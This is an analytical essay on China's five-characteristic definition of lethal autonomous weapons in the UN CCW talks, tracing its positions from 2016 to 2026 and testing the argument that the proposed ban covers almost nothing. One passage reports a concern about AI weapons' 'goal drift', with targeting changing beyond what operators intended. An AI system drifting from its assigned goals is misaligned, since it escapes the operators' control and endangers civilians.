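# China's five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons and the argument that they ban almost nothing

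## The UN talks and how China's definition came about

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is the United Nations' name for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States disagree about which weapons the name covers. In April 2018 China told a UN expert group in Geneva that such weapons have five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution (learning that takes the machine beyond human expectations). In the same week China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. Within days, Kania (2018) pointed out in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a highly autonomous weapon would fall outside this definition if it kept some limited human involvement and could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones,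 or if it had a failsafe for shutting it down. A ban based on the definition would not cover such weapons. Chinese delegates reject the charge that the definition is too narrow. In interviews for a study quoted in the forum post *China’s position on autonomous weapons*, some of them answered that weapons with no human oversight at all could soon be a reality, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

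### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 51 states negotiated in 1980. The convention is mostly procedural. Its bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, a state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. The convention has no mechanism for verification or enforcement. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, any party may propose a protocol on a new category of weapon. A ban on LAWS would most naturally take that form.

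The parties first met on the subject in 2014, and at the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) describes the group as open to all interested states, UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and registered non-governmental organisations. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, and she writes about the April meeting as a participant.

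Under the mandate printed in the *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the UN Group of Governmental Experts conducts its work and adopts its report by consensus. A new protocol then needs the agreement of all the parties to the convention. In November 2026, the conference of the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's account that an overwhelming majority had wanted such a mandate and Russia's objections blocked it.

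This rule encourages narrow definitions. If a definition covers weapons that a major military already owns, that military's government has a reason to block the treaty. A narrower definition is more likely to pass but restricts fewer weapons. States that reject this trade-off can negotiate outside the CCW. Norway led a group of states that did so on cluster munitions in 2007, and they had a treaty by May 2008, though without the unanimity that the CCW requires.

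Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Delegations in April 2018 discussed an underwater vessel, then under development, that would compare its sonar readings with an onboard ship register and withhold or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian ship. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander who could lawfully bomb an ammunition truck on an empty road might have to let it go when it stops beside a crowded market. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to spare civilians. For example, the CCW's protocol on mines requires an army that lays mines with no self-destruct mechanism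 to fence, mark and monitor the minefield.

The vessel's task is mostly recognition, which engineers can test. The commander's decision about the truck requires weighing two unlike things against each other. China made much the same distinction in its first paper on the subject.

### The paper of December 2016

China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), which it submitted to the conference that created the GGE, puts definition and scope first, as "the precondition and basis for discussion on its other aspects". A definition would have to settle how to measure levels of autonomy, where automation and remote control end and autonomy begins, and what part the human plays. China wanted strictness on the last point and dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots builds its whole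 proposal on the second phrase, arguing that states should prohibit any weapon that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control.

On legal questions, China sounded much closer to the campaigners. It wrote that IHL should in principle govern LAWS, but that whether such a system could distinguish combatants from civilians "remains doubtful", and that the system would be "incapable of proportionate decisions". Holding someone accountable for its use would also be difficult. Several Western governments prefer to rely on national weapons reviews. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. China acknowledged that such reviews had a positive role, but said that they vary from state to state and that their findings bind nobody. It therefore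 supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers, "to fill the legal gap".

The delegation saw some military merit in these weapons for missions in environments made very dangerous by nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It also expected them to lower the cost of war and so make war more frequent, and it asked states to exercise caution in using them until a solution was found. The delegation wanted other states to start by producing a definition, but its own paper raised questions for one without proposing any.

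The GGE held its first session in November 2017. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, Acheson (2017) reported from the meeting that most states wanted the group to continue its work the next year, and that a majority saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. It was already clear that states had no shared definition. Pytlak (2018), in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, recalled the following April that China had said some delegations were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys.

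### The week of 9–13 April 2018

Eighty-four states attended the second session. The chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, had asked for working papers in advance, and China's was one of seven. China finally gave a definition in its paper, CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7. In the wording Kania quotes, autonomy is the "absence of human intervention and control" from the beginning of a task to its end, and the other characteristics are just as absolute.

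The delegations set out their general positions on Monday 9 April. *One coin, two sides* (Pytlak, 2018) summarised them for a newsletter that campaigners circulate at the talks. Austria and the African Group supported a binding prohibition. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, the United States wanted neither, and Russia questioned the value of continuing such a speculative discussion without a working definition. Britain held that national weapons reviews were enough to determine whether a new weapon is legal, but Pakistan disagreed.

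That day and the next, the group debated "characterisation", a word that let states discuss definitions without committing themselves to one. In the UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018), Gill distinguished four ways of going about it:

- The separative approach sets aside characteristics that have nothing to do with the purposes of the CCW and gathers those that clearly do.
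- The cumulative approach puts proposed characteristics on a master list, then checks each against technical, legal or political criteria.
- The accountability approach asks which functions and decisions people hand over to machines, and avoids technical levels of autonomy.
- The purpose-oriented approach starts from the consequences that states want or fear and works back to the weapons.

The name of the second approach is easy to misunderstand. Including a characteristic on Gill's master list did not imply that a weapon had to have every listed characteristic to count as a lethal autonomous weapon. Most of the later criticism of China's definition depends on a separate question, which is whether a weapon must have all five of China's characteristics to count.

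China told the meeting that any definition of LAWS should include its five characteristics. Pytlak's state-by-state record shows that the replies varied. Belgium came nearest to China, as it also considered total autonomy in the lethal decision important and mentioned some form of stop button. Switzerland disagreed about the button, saying that states should not rule out a system merely because it has an off switch. Pakistan counted any system that can kill without human input as LAWS. Ireland, Austria and Switzerland objected to the word "lethal", and the ICRC agreed that lethality was not a relevant factor.

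Other big military powers at the talks that week also commonly favored narrow definitions that covered no weapons in service. France and Britain both held that LAWS did not yet exist, and Russia wanted any definition to exclude existing highly automated systems. China's definition was unusual because it set so many conditions and because China asked for a ban at the end of the week.

In the debate on characterisation, delegations felt they could leave lethality, self-learning and whether a weapon can be stopped for later, which postponed three of China's five points. The group still had no agreed definition when it adopted its report at the end of its August session, and it noted that self-learning and "self-evolution" needed further study.

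From Wednesday the group discussed the human role in the use of force, where there was more agreement. Delegations of all kinds affirmed the importance of human control, supervision or judgement, though their terms differed. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' summary includes a call for measures against indiscriminate killing "caused by breakaway of human control", and adds that the concept of meaningful human control needs elaboration first. The summary does not attribute this passage, but its wording is so close to a sentence Kania quotes from China's paper that China is the likely source. If so, China had softened its position a little since 2016, when it objected that the phrase was unusable.

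On Friday 13 April, when the agenda reached options for action, China announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems. The campaigners said in a closing statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2018), that they had heard this from China "for the first time" that morning. When they asked what the call covered, China confirmed that it covered only use. Wareham therefore listed China among the 26 states calling for a ban, with an asterisk. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, and the meeting took no formal decisions.

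This was China's first outright call for a ban, but in 2016 it had already wanted a protocol on the use of LAWS and had named as its model a protocol that prohibits a weapon. Its position had therefore changed less than it seemed to people who were counting the states that supported a ban.

### What changed between 2016, 2018 and 2022

China's position paper of April 2018 does not fit the rest of this sequence. As Kania noticed, it omitted the support for a binding protocol that China had given in 2016, and referred only to "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". It also described national weapons reviews more positively than China had when explaining why they could not meet the concern. A few days after the paper appeared, the delegation asked for a ban. Kania reads this as deliberate ambiguity that keeps China's options open. That may be right, but the paper and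 the speech could also differ because China's position was still changing, and the public record does not settle which explanation is correct.

Another change seems to matter more for the definition. In 2016 China said that LAWS would probably kill indiscriminately, and gave this as a reason for new law. In 2018 it made indiscriminate effect part of the definition of LAWS. An autonomous weapon that distinguished soldiers from civilians rather well would answer one of China's 2016 doubts, but the doubt about proportionality would remain, and a protocol should still govern the weapon. Under the 2018 definition, the same weapon would not count as LAWS at all.

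China had also asked for a strict account of the human role, and its definition is strict in that it covers only weapons over which humans have no control at any point in the task.

In April 2018 China used the five characteristics to define LAWS as a whole. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them almost word for word, but uses them to define only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China says states should prohibit. Weapons in the "acceptable" class may be highly autonomous, but they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. China added that this classification would not hamper further discussion of the definition of LAWS. It proposed a much wider focus for that discussion, on autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload, but warned that the broader the talks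 became, the harder it would be to reach any outcome.

In the 2022 paper, China also proposed a legal instrument to prohibit weapons that have all five characteristics, putting in one text the definition and the proposed ban that the April 2018 documents had kept separate. Anyone who cites "China's definition of LAWS" therefore has to say which year they mean. Under the 2018 paper, an autonomous weapon with a working off switch was not LAWS. The 2022 paper covers such a weapon, but lets each government decide how to regulate it if it also meets the other conditions for the acceptable class.

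## The five characteristics, one by one

China's wording of the five characteristics barely changed between 2018 and 2022. Each characteristic describes something that people fear in autonomous weapons, and each contains a word or two whose meaning negotiators would have to settle before a government could tell whether the definition covered a given weapon.

### Lethality

In 2022 China defined lethality as "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". Reconnaissance drones and other unarmed machines don't meet this condition, nor do machines that carry only jammers. China defended the condition by arguing that the CCW does not aim to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that a discussion that strayed from lethality could hardly be objective about the effects of AI.

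China did not say how large a payload is sufficient, and the answer depends on the target. A small drone carrying a grenade's worth of explosive can kill a person but may not damage a tank. The word "means" presumably covers guns and other weapons that carry no explosive charge.

Weapons that injure without killing are a harder case. A weapon that could only maim would fail the lethality condition and so would not count, even though China's own description of indiscriminate effect mentions "killing and maiming". The protocol on blinding lasers, which China has twice named as its model for a treaty, prohibits a weapon that permanently blinds people without killing them.

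In April 2018, several delegations wanted to drop the word "lethal". Some objected to it outright. Pytlak recorded that Sweden and Canada had come to see it as unhelpful, and that Estonia thought weapons could be lethal in practice but that lethality did not define any of them. Other delegations answered that the word was essential because it was in the group's mandate. The GGE on LAWS later worked around the dispute in its *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft of elements for a possible instrument. Under that draft, a system still counts as LAWS if it can be used without loss of life, for instance to destroy objects or cause injury.

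### Autonomy

China defines autonomy as the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". Kania took this to mean that even limited human involvement removes a weapon from the class. The wording could also be read much more broadly, to cover any weapon that isn't under human control for the entire process. But China also wrote in 2022 that systems under constant human control can have "a high degree of autonomy", so it evidently meant something more extreme when it listed autonomy among the five characteristics.

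A person nearly always decides to launch a weapon or switch it on. If that decision counts as intervention in the process, almost no weapon can be autonomous. China's description of termination includes the words "once started", which suggests that the process begins after that decision. The US Defense Department's definition explicitly covers weapons that need no further human intervention "once activated".

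China's text does not make clear whether a crew that makes choices before launch has intervened in the task or only set it. The crew might load a library of radar signals into a missile, or draw a box on a map and tell the machine to attack any tank inside it. Under the rolling text, a system remains LAWS even if a human operator has set the parameters of the target. In September 2026 the group's chair drew a finer distinction, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He separated a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses what to attack. Giving the system only a class does not take it out of the group's characterisation.

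The word "task" is also unclear. China divides the "killing chain" into observation, orientation, decision and action, and holds that autonomy outside this chain raises no humanitarian concern. Suppose a pilot flies a drone by remote control to a battlefield, then releases it to find and attack targets alone. The drone can count as autonomous if the task is the killing chain, but not if the task is the whole flight, because a pilot controlled part of it, even though the killing is the same. According to the UN Group of Governmental Experts, delegations raised this problem in 2018, pointing out that a semi-autonomous machine can be highly autonomous in its critical functions, while a highly autonomous machine can have no autonomy in them.

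Elsewhere China treats autonomy as a matter of degree. In 2022 it wrote that regulation should vary with the scenario and with "different degrees of autonomous capabilities". Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, likewise found that China's understanding of human–machine interaction "encompasses many shades of grey". The characteristic itself does not allow for degrees. Russia's position in April 2018, that even highly autonomous systems are always under human control, implies that no weapon has it.

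### Impossibility of termination

A weapon has this characteristic if "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation". China's earlier wording, from 2018, was "terminate the device". The change could matter for a swarm, because shooting down one drone terminates a device while the operation goes on. In both versions, "no way" must mean that the weapon's own side has no way to stop it, since an enemy can in principle destroy any weapon.

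Most ordinary ammunition meets this condition, since nobody can call back a bullet or an unguided shell. This causes little concern because a person has aimed the round and it lands soon afterwards. The same property is more alarming in a machine that searches for its own targets for hours, but China set no minimum duration.

Jamming raises a different problem, because a stop command usually travels by radio and armies routinely jam each other's radios. If the test is whether the designers gave the weapon a stop function, a drone that has one is outside the definition even while an enemy blocks the signal. If the test is whether the operator can stop the drone at that moment, the same drone could move in and out of the definition during a single flight. The words "no way" fit the design test better, since a stop button is a way to terminate the operation even if it sometimes fails. But under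 that test, a weapon is outside the definition even if its stop button fails in the conditions where a commander most needs it. Engineers can partly solve the problem by programming a drone to land or ditch when it loses contact.

Timers are a borderline case because a munition that destroys itself after an hour will stop, but nobody can make it stop sooner. In April 2018 delegations discussed whether systems with a manual override, a self-destruct or a self-deactivation function fell within the group's mandate. The rolling text follows Switzerland's view that an off switch should not exclude a weapon, whereas China's definition excludes any weapon that has one. The rolling text includes timely deactivation "and/or" mechanisms by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself among the measures that states should take for any LAWS. A weapon with all of these features is therefore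 still LAWS under that text.

### Indiscriminate effect

China's 2022 paper replaces the 2018 paper's "indiscriminate effect" with "indiscriminate killing", but the explanation is nearly the same. The device will carry out its mission of killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".

If "indiscriminate" literally means attacking regardless of targets, almost no weapon with a sensor or trigger qualifies. A missile that homes on radar signals does not attack anything that isn't transmitting, and a mouse is too light to set off a landmine. China more plausibly meant that the device takes no account of whether a target is lawful. On that reading, the radar-homing missile may count as indiscriminate, since it responds to a signal and cannot detect who is standing beside the antenna.

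China also joined conditions, scenarios and targets with "and", so a weapon may have to disregard all three to count as indiscriminate. A drone that reliably recognises military trucks but does not detect the crowd around one takes account of the target but not the scenario. Its attack could breach the rule of proportionality, yet the drone would arguably not be indiscriminate in China's sense.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a similar example about time. An army borrows a civilian bus to move soldiers, then returns it to civilian service before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, but it is a lawful target only while the army is using it. For this reason, the ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It also sees a significant risk that autonomous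 weapons aimed at people would attack wounded or surrendering soldiers. A machine could make that mistake even if it were very good at telling uniforms from civilian clothes.

The rolling text repeats IHL's existing prohibition on inherently indiscriminate weapons. It also adds a broader prohibition on using LAWS when users cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. A weapon with a fairly good target filter could violate this second prohibition if it were unpredictable. China's wording has no equivalent, except perhaps the characteristic of evolution.

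### Evolution

An evolving device learns autonomously by interacting with its environment, and so can "expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations". The learning has to happen in use, so a drone whose maker trained its recognition software on millions of images and then froze the software before delivery does not have this characteristic, however capable it is. China's text does not settle whether a system is learning if its software stays fixed but it stores what it encounters in memory and acts differently the next day.

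The device's learning must also produce results that exceed human expectations, and China did not say whose. A conscript may be surprised by something the designers planned. If the designers' expectations are the standard, the characteristic is very hard to test for, because once testers have seen a new ability in trials, they expect it and it no longer qualifies. A review before deployment could at most find that the device can keep learning without a known limit. Testers could confirm that it exceeds expectations only after it did something unforeseen, possibly in combat. Someone at the April 2018 meeting raised a related difficulty, asking whether a self-learning weapon would need a new legal review every time it was used.

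Delegations at that meeting also worried that self-learning might let a machine redefine its targets. The rolling text addresses this more directly than China's wording does. It calls on states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Inspectors can check a machine's behaviour against written parameters much more easily than against what people expected.

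China recognised part of the problem in 2022, when it encouraged states to work out "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", saying that the technologies were still developing. It did not ask for such criteria on lethality, termination or indiscriminate killing, although those characteristics have gaps too. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still wanted consensus on "working characterisations" and on the scope of regulation before states negotiated a treaty.

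### How the five combine

On the cumulative reading, a weapon falls under the definition only if it has all five characteristics at once. Let L, A, T, I and E stand for the sets of weapons that are lethal, autonomous, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate and evolving. The class is then

L ∩ A ∩ T ∩ I ∩ E

which contains only the weapons that belong to every one of the sets. An extra condition can remove weapons from this class and can never add any. If each condition let through half of all weapons, independently of the others, one weapon in 32 would pass all five.

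The five characteristics are not independent. If a working stop command counts as a form of human control, a weapon that has one already fails the autonomy condition, so the impossibility of termination rules out few additional weapons. Evolution and indiscriminate effect, on the other hand, are hard to combine. A machine that attacks everything has little use for learning about targets, and one that learns from its surroundings would normally come to treat different things differently. A weapon could have both characteristics, but this is probably rarer than it would be if they were independent.

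In paragraph 11 of its 2022 paper, China wrote that the basic characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five. This leaves the list open, but it can be read in two ways. States might add a sixth characteristic that a weapon must also have, which would narrow the class further. Or the five might be examples of what can make a weapon unacceptable, so a weapon with only some of them could qualify.

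China was more definite in paragraph 12, where it suggested a legal instrument to prohibit systems "with all of the five characteristics". Strictly, this makes the five together sufficient for prohibition and leaves open what should happen to a weapon with four. But it is the only prohibition whose scope China specified in the paper, and it is consistent with China's 2018 statement to the group that any definition of LAWS should include all five. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako interprets the five as cumulative and reports that China kept to this threshold through the group's 2025 sessions.

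An alternative on which any single characteristic is enough can be set aside, because it would prohibit every rifle for being lethal. A more sensible version treats lethality and autonomy as the subject of the talks and prohibits a lethal autonomous weapon that has at least one of the remaining characteristics:

L ∩ A ∩ (T ∪ I ∪ E)

Paragraph 5 of the 2022 paper gives this reading some support, since China proposed there that the talks focus on autonomous platforms with a lethal payload. The ban would then cover lethal autonomous weapons that nobody can stop, that attack indiscriminately or that learn in unforeseen ways, and any one of these faults would be enough. Paragraph 11 can be read this way, but the reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 12 or with China's warning that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence, so the cumulative reading better describes what China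 has proposed.

### Five test cases

The table applies both readings to four kinds of weapon and one imagined weapon. A question mark means the answer depends on an unclear term or on the model of weapon.

| Weapon | Lethality | Autonomy | Impossibility of termination | Indiscriminate effect | Evolution | Covered on the cumulative reading | Covered on the alternative reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
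| Close-in defence gun | Yes? | No? | No | No? | No | No | No? |
| Anti-personnel landmine | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | No | No | Yes? |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No? | No | No | Yes? |
| Learning drone swarm with a stop command | Yes | Yes? | No? | No? | Yes? | No? | Yes? |
| Imagined weapon with all five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A close-in defence gun protects a ship or base by shooting down incoming missiles. In April 2018, delegations described such systems as engaging incoming targets autonomously according to clearly defined parameters. They also studied a system for defending against rockets, artillery and mortars, which is automated for speed but lets a human operator intervene. The gun's shells can kill people, but its intended targets are missiles, so whether it meets the lethality characteristic is open to argument. Whether it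 meets the autonomy characteristic depends on the mode, because the crew of some guns can either approve each engagement or watch while the gun fires by itself. Switzerland told the meeting not to rule out systems that can switch this way, from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous operation.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, the best-known radar-hunting type, has no operator guiding it after launch. The later Harop, a closely related weapon, has a data link that lets an operator call off the attack. Neither has to learn in flight, but the data link means they differ on the autonomy and termination characteristics.

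Whether the swarm falls within the class can depend on its radio link. With a reliable stop command, it is outside the class on the cumulative reading, whatever it learns. It could fall inside if jamming counts as making termination impossible and the swarm has also learned to attack without regard to targets.

The landmine is the oldest weapon in the table and comes closest to the imagined one. Nobody controls it once soldiers have laid it, it has no off switch, and it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Each of these points can be disputed. Some mines destroy themselves after a set time, and many small ones maim more often than they kill. China also wants the group to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, and a pressure-plate mine might count as automatic. Even so, a mine arguably has four of the five characteristics and clearly lacks only evolution.

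Others have also drawn on mines to define LAWS. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of North Carolina that proposes the landmine treaty's definition as a starting point. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed prohibiting LAWS that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the phrase treaties use to define anti-personnel mines. A sensor-guided gun that fired at anyone who approached would be banned under the ICRC's proposal. Under China's definition on the cumulative reading, the same gun would be outside the prohibited class as long as it never learned anything. It would also be outside China's "acceptable" class, because nobody controls it, so the 2022 paper leaves it unclassified.

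## Whether the definition bans almost nothing

Of the five test cases, only the imagined weapon clearly has all five characteristics. Critics think the same would be true of nearly any list of real weapons. None of them sets out the narrow-ban critique in full, but together they make the following argument:

1. A weapon falls under the ban only if it has all five characteristics. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, reads China's proposal this way.
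2. No military would want a weapon with all five, because it could neither aim it nor stop it. A reader's comment quoted with the forum post *China’s position on autonomous weapons* puts this bluntly: the law would not apply to anything that anyone would have tried to make, short of a superintelligence.
3. IHL already forbids attacks with a weapon that kills regardless of its target. None of the critics relies on this step, but it follows from the rule of distinction.
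4. The autonomous weapons that armies are building lack at least one of the five characteristics. Mako says this of many Chinese projects, and Kania made the same point in general terms in 2018.
5. The ban would therefore cost its supporters little, as Mako argues, and might make other autonomous weapons look legitimate, which is Kania's worry.

### Requiring all five at once

China justifies its high threshold by citing the needs of national defence. In 2022 it wrote that a weapon may be autonomous at only some stages of the killing chain, and that such a weapon is not necessarily indiscriminate. It concluded that "general prohibitions or restrictions" could undermine countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

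This is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon. A close-in defence gun may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, and a ship whose crew had to approve each shot might not survive. It is a much weaker argument for requiring all five characteristics, because states could ban far more than China proposes without banning the gun. If they banned every lethal autonomous weapon that attacks without regard to its targets, whether or not it also learns, the gun would remain legal. So would almost anything else a country needs to defend itself, except possibly landmines.

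Landmines may explain the condition on evolution, since they arguably have the other four characteristics. China noted in its *Working paper* (2025) that it belongs to all five of the CCW's protocols, including the one on mines. In August 2026 its delegate told the GGE that the talks should leave out long-established technologies and conventional weapons that international law already regulates, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Keeping mines out of a discussion about AI would be a sensible purpose for the condition, although China has not given this reason. States could do the same by excluding mines by name.

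### Who would want such a weapon

Kania doubted that the Chinese military would use fully autonomous weapons in battle, mainly because of its command culture. She wrote that it concentrates control at the top and hesitates to give its own people more freedom, let alone machines. It must also keep the Communist Party in power, and she mentioned a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the party. She added that AI was still too immature for such weapons to be an advantage. Eight years of progress have weakened that last reason, but her argument about command does not depend on the state of the technology.

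Some militaries do want weapons they cannot stop. Armies have bought landmines and the Harpy, and a drone that needs no radio link is clearly useful when the enemy is jamming. At the United Nations session in August 2026, Türkiye raised the concern that one requirement in the draft would constrain systems that need some autonomy to finish a mission, or to defend themselves, when communications fail. Armies have much less use for a weapon that cannot be stopped and also attacks indiscriminately, since it could attack their own troops. The critique depends only on this last claim, which is probably true of professional armies.

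It is less obviously true of other users, since a group that wants to terrorise a town may not care whom it kills. The ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons made to attack people, and that criminals and terrorists may use them.

A weapon could also acquire the five characteristics without anyone intending it to. INHR, an organisation that brings together specialists from the leading AI weapon states, told the GGE in August 2026 that the behaviour of AI agents may evolve over time and that militaries need safeguards against "goal drift". If a swarm's choice of targets drifted while jamming cut it off from its operators, the swarm might come to meet China's definition. A ban on use would do little to prevent this, because the weapon would still have been outside the definition when the commander launched it.

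### What humanitarian law already forbids

A commander who sends a machine into an inhabited area to kill regardless of target already breaks the rule of distinction, so China's ban would largely repeat existing law. It could still be useful, because a protocol that names a weapon gives governments less room to argue that their own version of it is lawful. China made a related point in 2016, when it complained that national weapons reviews vary and are not binding.

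The comparison with blinding lasers, China's preferred model, is less favourable to its definition. When states adopted the protocol against such lasers in 1995, armies were developing them and governments disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited them. The protocol settled that dispute and ended development projects. Hardly anyone claims that a weapon that kills regardless of target would be lawful, so banning such weapons would not settle a comparable dispute.

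Some of the same criticism applies to the text that the GGE completed in September 2026. According to Türkiye, the chair had explained that the text restates existing obligations and creates no new ones. The ICRC asked for further prohibitions partly so that the text would not "merely restate the provisions of IHL".

### The weapons that armies are building

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls autonomous weapons "already a reality" and defines them as any weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, as saying that armies already use them on the battlefield and in broader environments. But experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. Stop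 Killer Robots later told the GGE that reports of use and testing were rising, including reports of systems that could detect and kill people autonomously.

Neither organisation measured these weapons against China's five characteristics. Mako writes in his Lieber Institute article that the threshold excludes a wide range of emerging capabilities, many of them under development in China, but he does not assess them individually. His conclusion is still very likely correct, because armies buy autonomous weapons to find particular kinds of target, and a weapon that does this well does not kill regardless of targets.

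Kania contrasts China's five characteristics with the Chinese military's own dictionary of terms, which in 2011 defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The entry sets no condition about whether anyone can stop the weapon or whether it learns. It hardly overlaps with the five characteristics, because a weapon that can distinguish enemy targets would normally lack the indiscriminate effect they require.

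This suggests that the AI weapons that interested Chinese officers fall outside the diplomats' definition. It does not prove that China contradicted itself, because the dictionary explains a broad technical term, and Kania notes that military thinking has changed since 2011.

The Chinese delegates gave their reply, that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, in interviews with Qiao-Franco and Bode, whose study appeared in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*. The study uses practice theory, which explains a country's position by what its various groups do, without assuming that the state has a single view. It found that practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy pull China's position on human control in different directions. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how diplomats understood the definition, but weaker evidence of what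 the military expected from it.

Qiao-Franco and Bode themselves judged that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for legal regulation. The delegates may well have been right about the pace of technology, but a weapon without oversight meets only the condition on autonomy, and perhaps the one on termination. Progress in AI could also make evolution more common, as systems learn more while in use. But it would probably make indiscriminate effects less common, because better recognition software makes a weapon more selective. Almost no weapons might therefore meet all five conditions, however fast the technology advanced.

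### The "acceptable" class

Mako's main concern about weapons outside the ban is accountability. IHL requires commanders to answer for violations of distinction and proportionality. In the Lieber Institute article, Mako argues that it becomes considerably harder to say who is responsible when a machine has substantial autonomy and the human role is only what China calls "appropriate" involvement. For example, an officer supervising twenty drones might have four seconds to cancel an attack by one of them. The officer would have some control over that attack, but a court might hesitate to blame the officer for it, and might be just as hesitant to blame the programmer or the general who approved the mission.

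China can answer that its proposal would also regulate the weapons it does not ban, as "acceptable" systems. The conditions for that class (constant human control, suspension at any time and compliance with IHL) are strict if taken literally. People can suspend a weapon "at any time" only if they keep a working link to it throughout the mission, so the Harpy would not qualify, and neither would a drone that keeps flying when its link is jammed. The GGE's December 2025 draft was more lenient because it allowed a self-destruct mechanism instead of a stop command. If states were barred from fielding any weapon that failed China's conditions, the proposal would be one of the most restrictive on offer, and the argument that it bans almost nothing would fail.

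However, China did not propose any such obligation. It wrote that countries "should decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism", based on their national situation. It encouraged them to train the people who develop and use these weapons, to show more self-restraint in research and development, and to exchange case studies. It also suggested that states might give priority to ethical norms. Nobody outside a government would check whether its weapons were under human control. The objection that China made to national weapons reviews in 2016 could also be made to these arrangements. Mako points out that China, as a party to the first Additional Protocol, has to conduct such reviews itself but reveals very little about them. He finds the other major powers similarly secretive.

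This matters for Kania's worry that a narrow ban might legitimise the weapons it does not cover. The legitimacy would be political rather than legal. A government could advertise its support for a ban while developing highly autonomous weapons outside the definition, though IHL would still apply to them. China's 2022 paper makes this easier in one respect, because it applies the word "acceptable" to weapons with a high degree of autonomy. But it also lists conditions that critics can hold China to, which the 2018 definition did not. Without a treaty, there is no way yet to see whether a ban would have the effect Kania describes.

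### How Russia, the GGE and the ICRC draw the line

Russia's definition was similarly narrow, but it excluded weapons more directly. The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) proposed that existing military systems with a high degree of autonomy should not count as LAWS. Russia argued that automation helps weapons comply with IHL by making them more accurate. It opposed even discussing drones as LAWS, and it quoted a definition from its defence ministry that excludes mines by name. It also warned against dividing weapons into "bad" and "good" ones, a division close to the one China made four years later.

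Russia excludes weapons that already exist, while China excludes weapons based on what they do, so a new weapon that can be switched off might still be LAWS for Russia but would fall outside China's definition. But Russia wanted no new prohibition even on the weapons it did count. It repeated this position in September 2026 and said that states should decide for themselves how to control such weapons, according to the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

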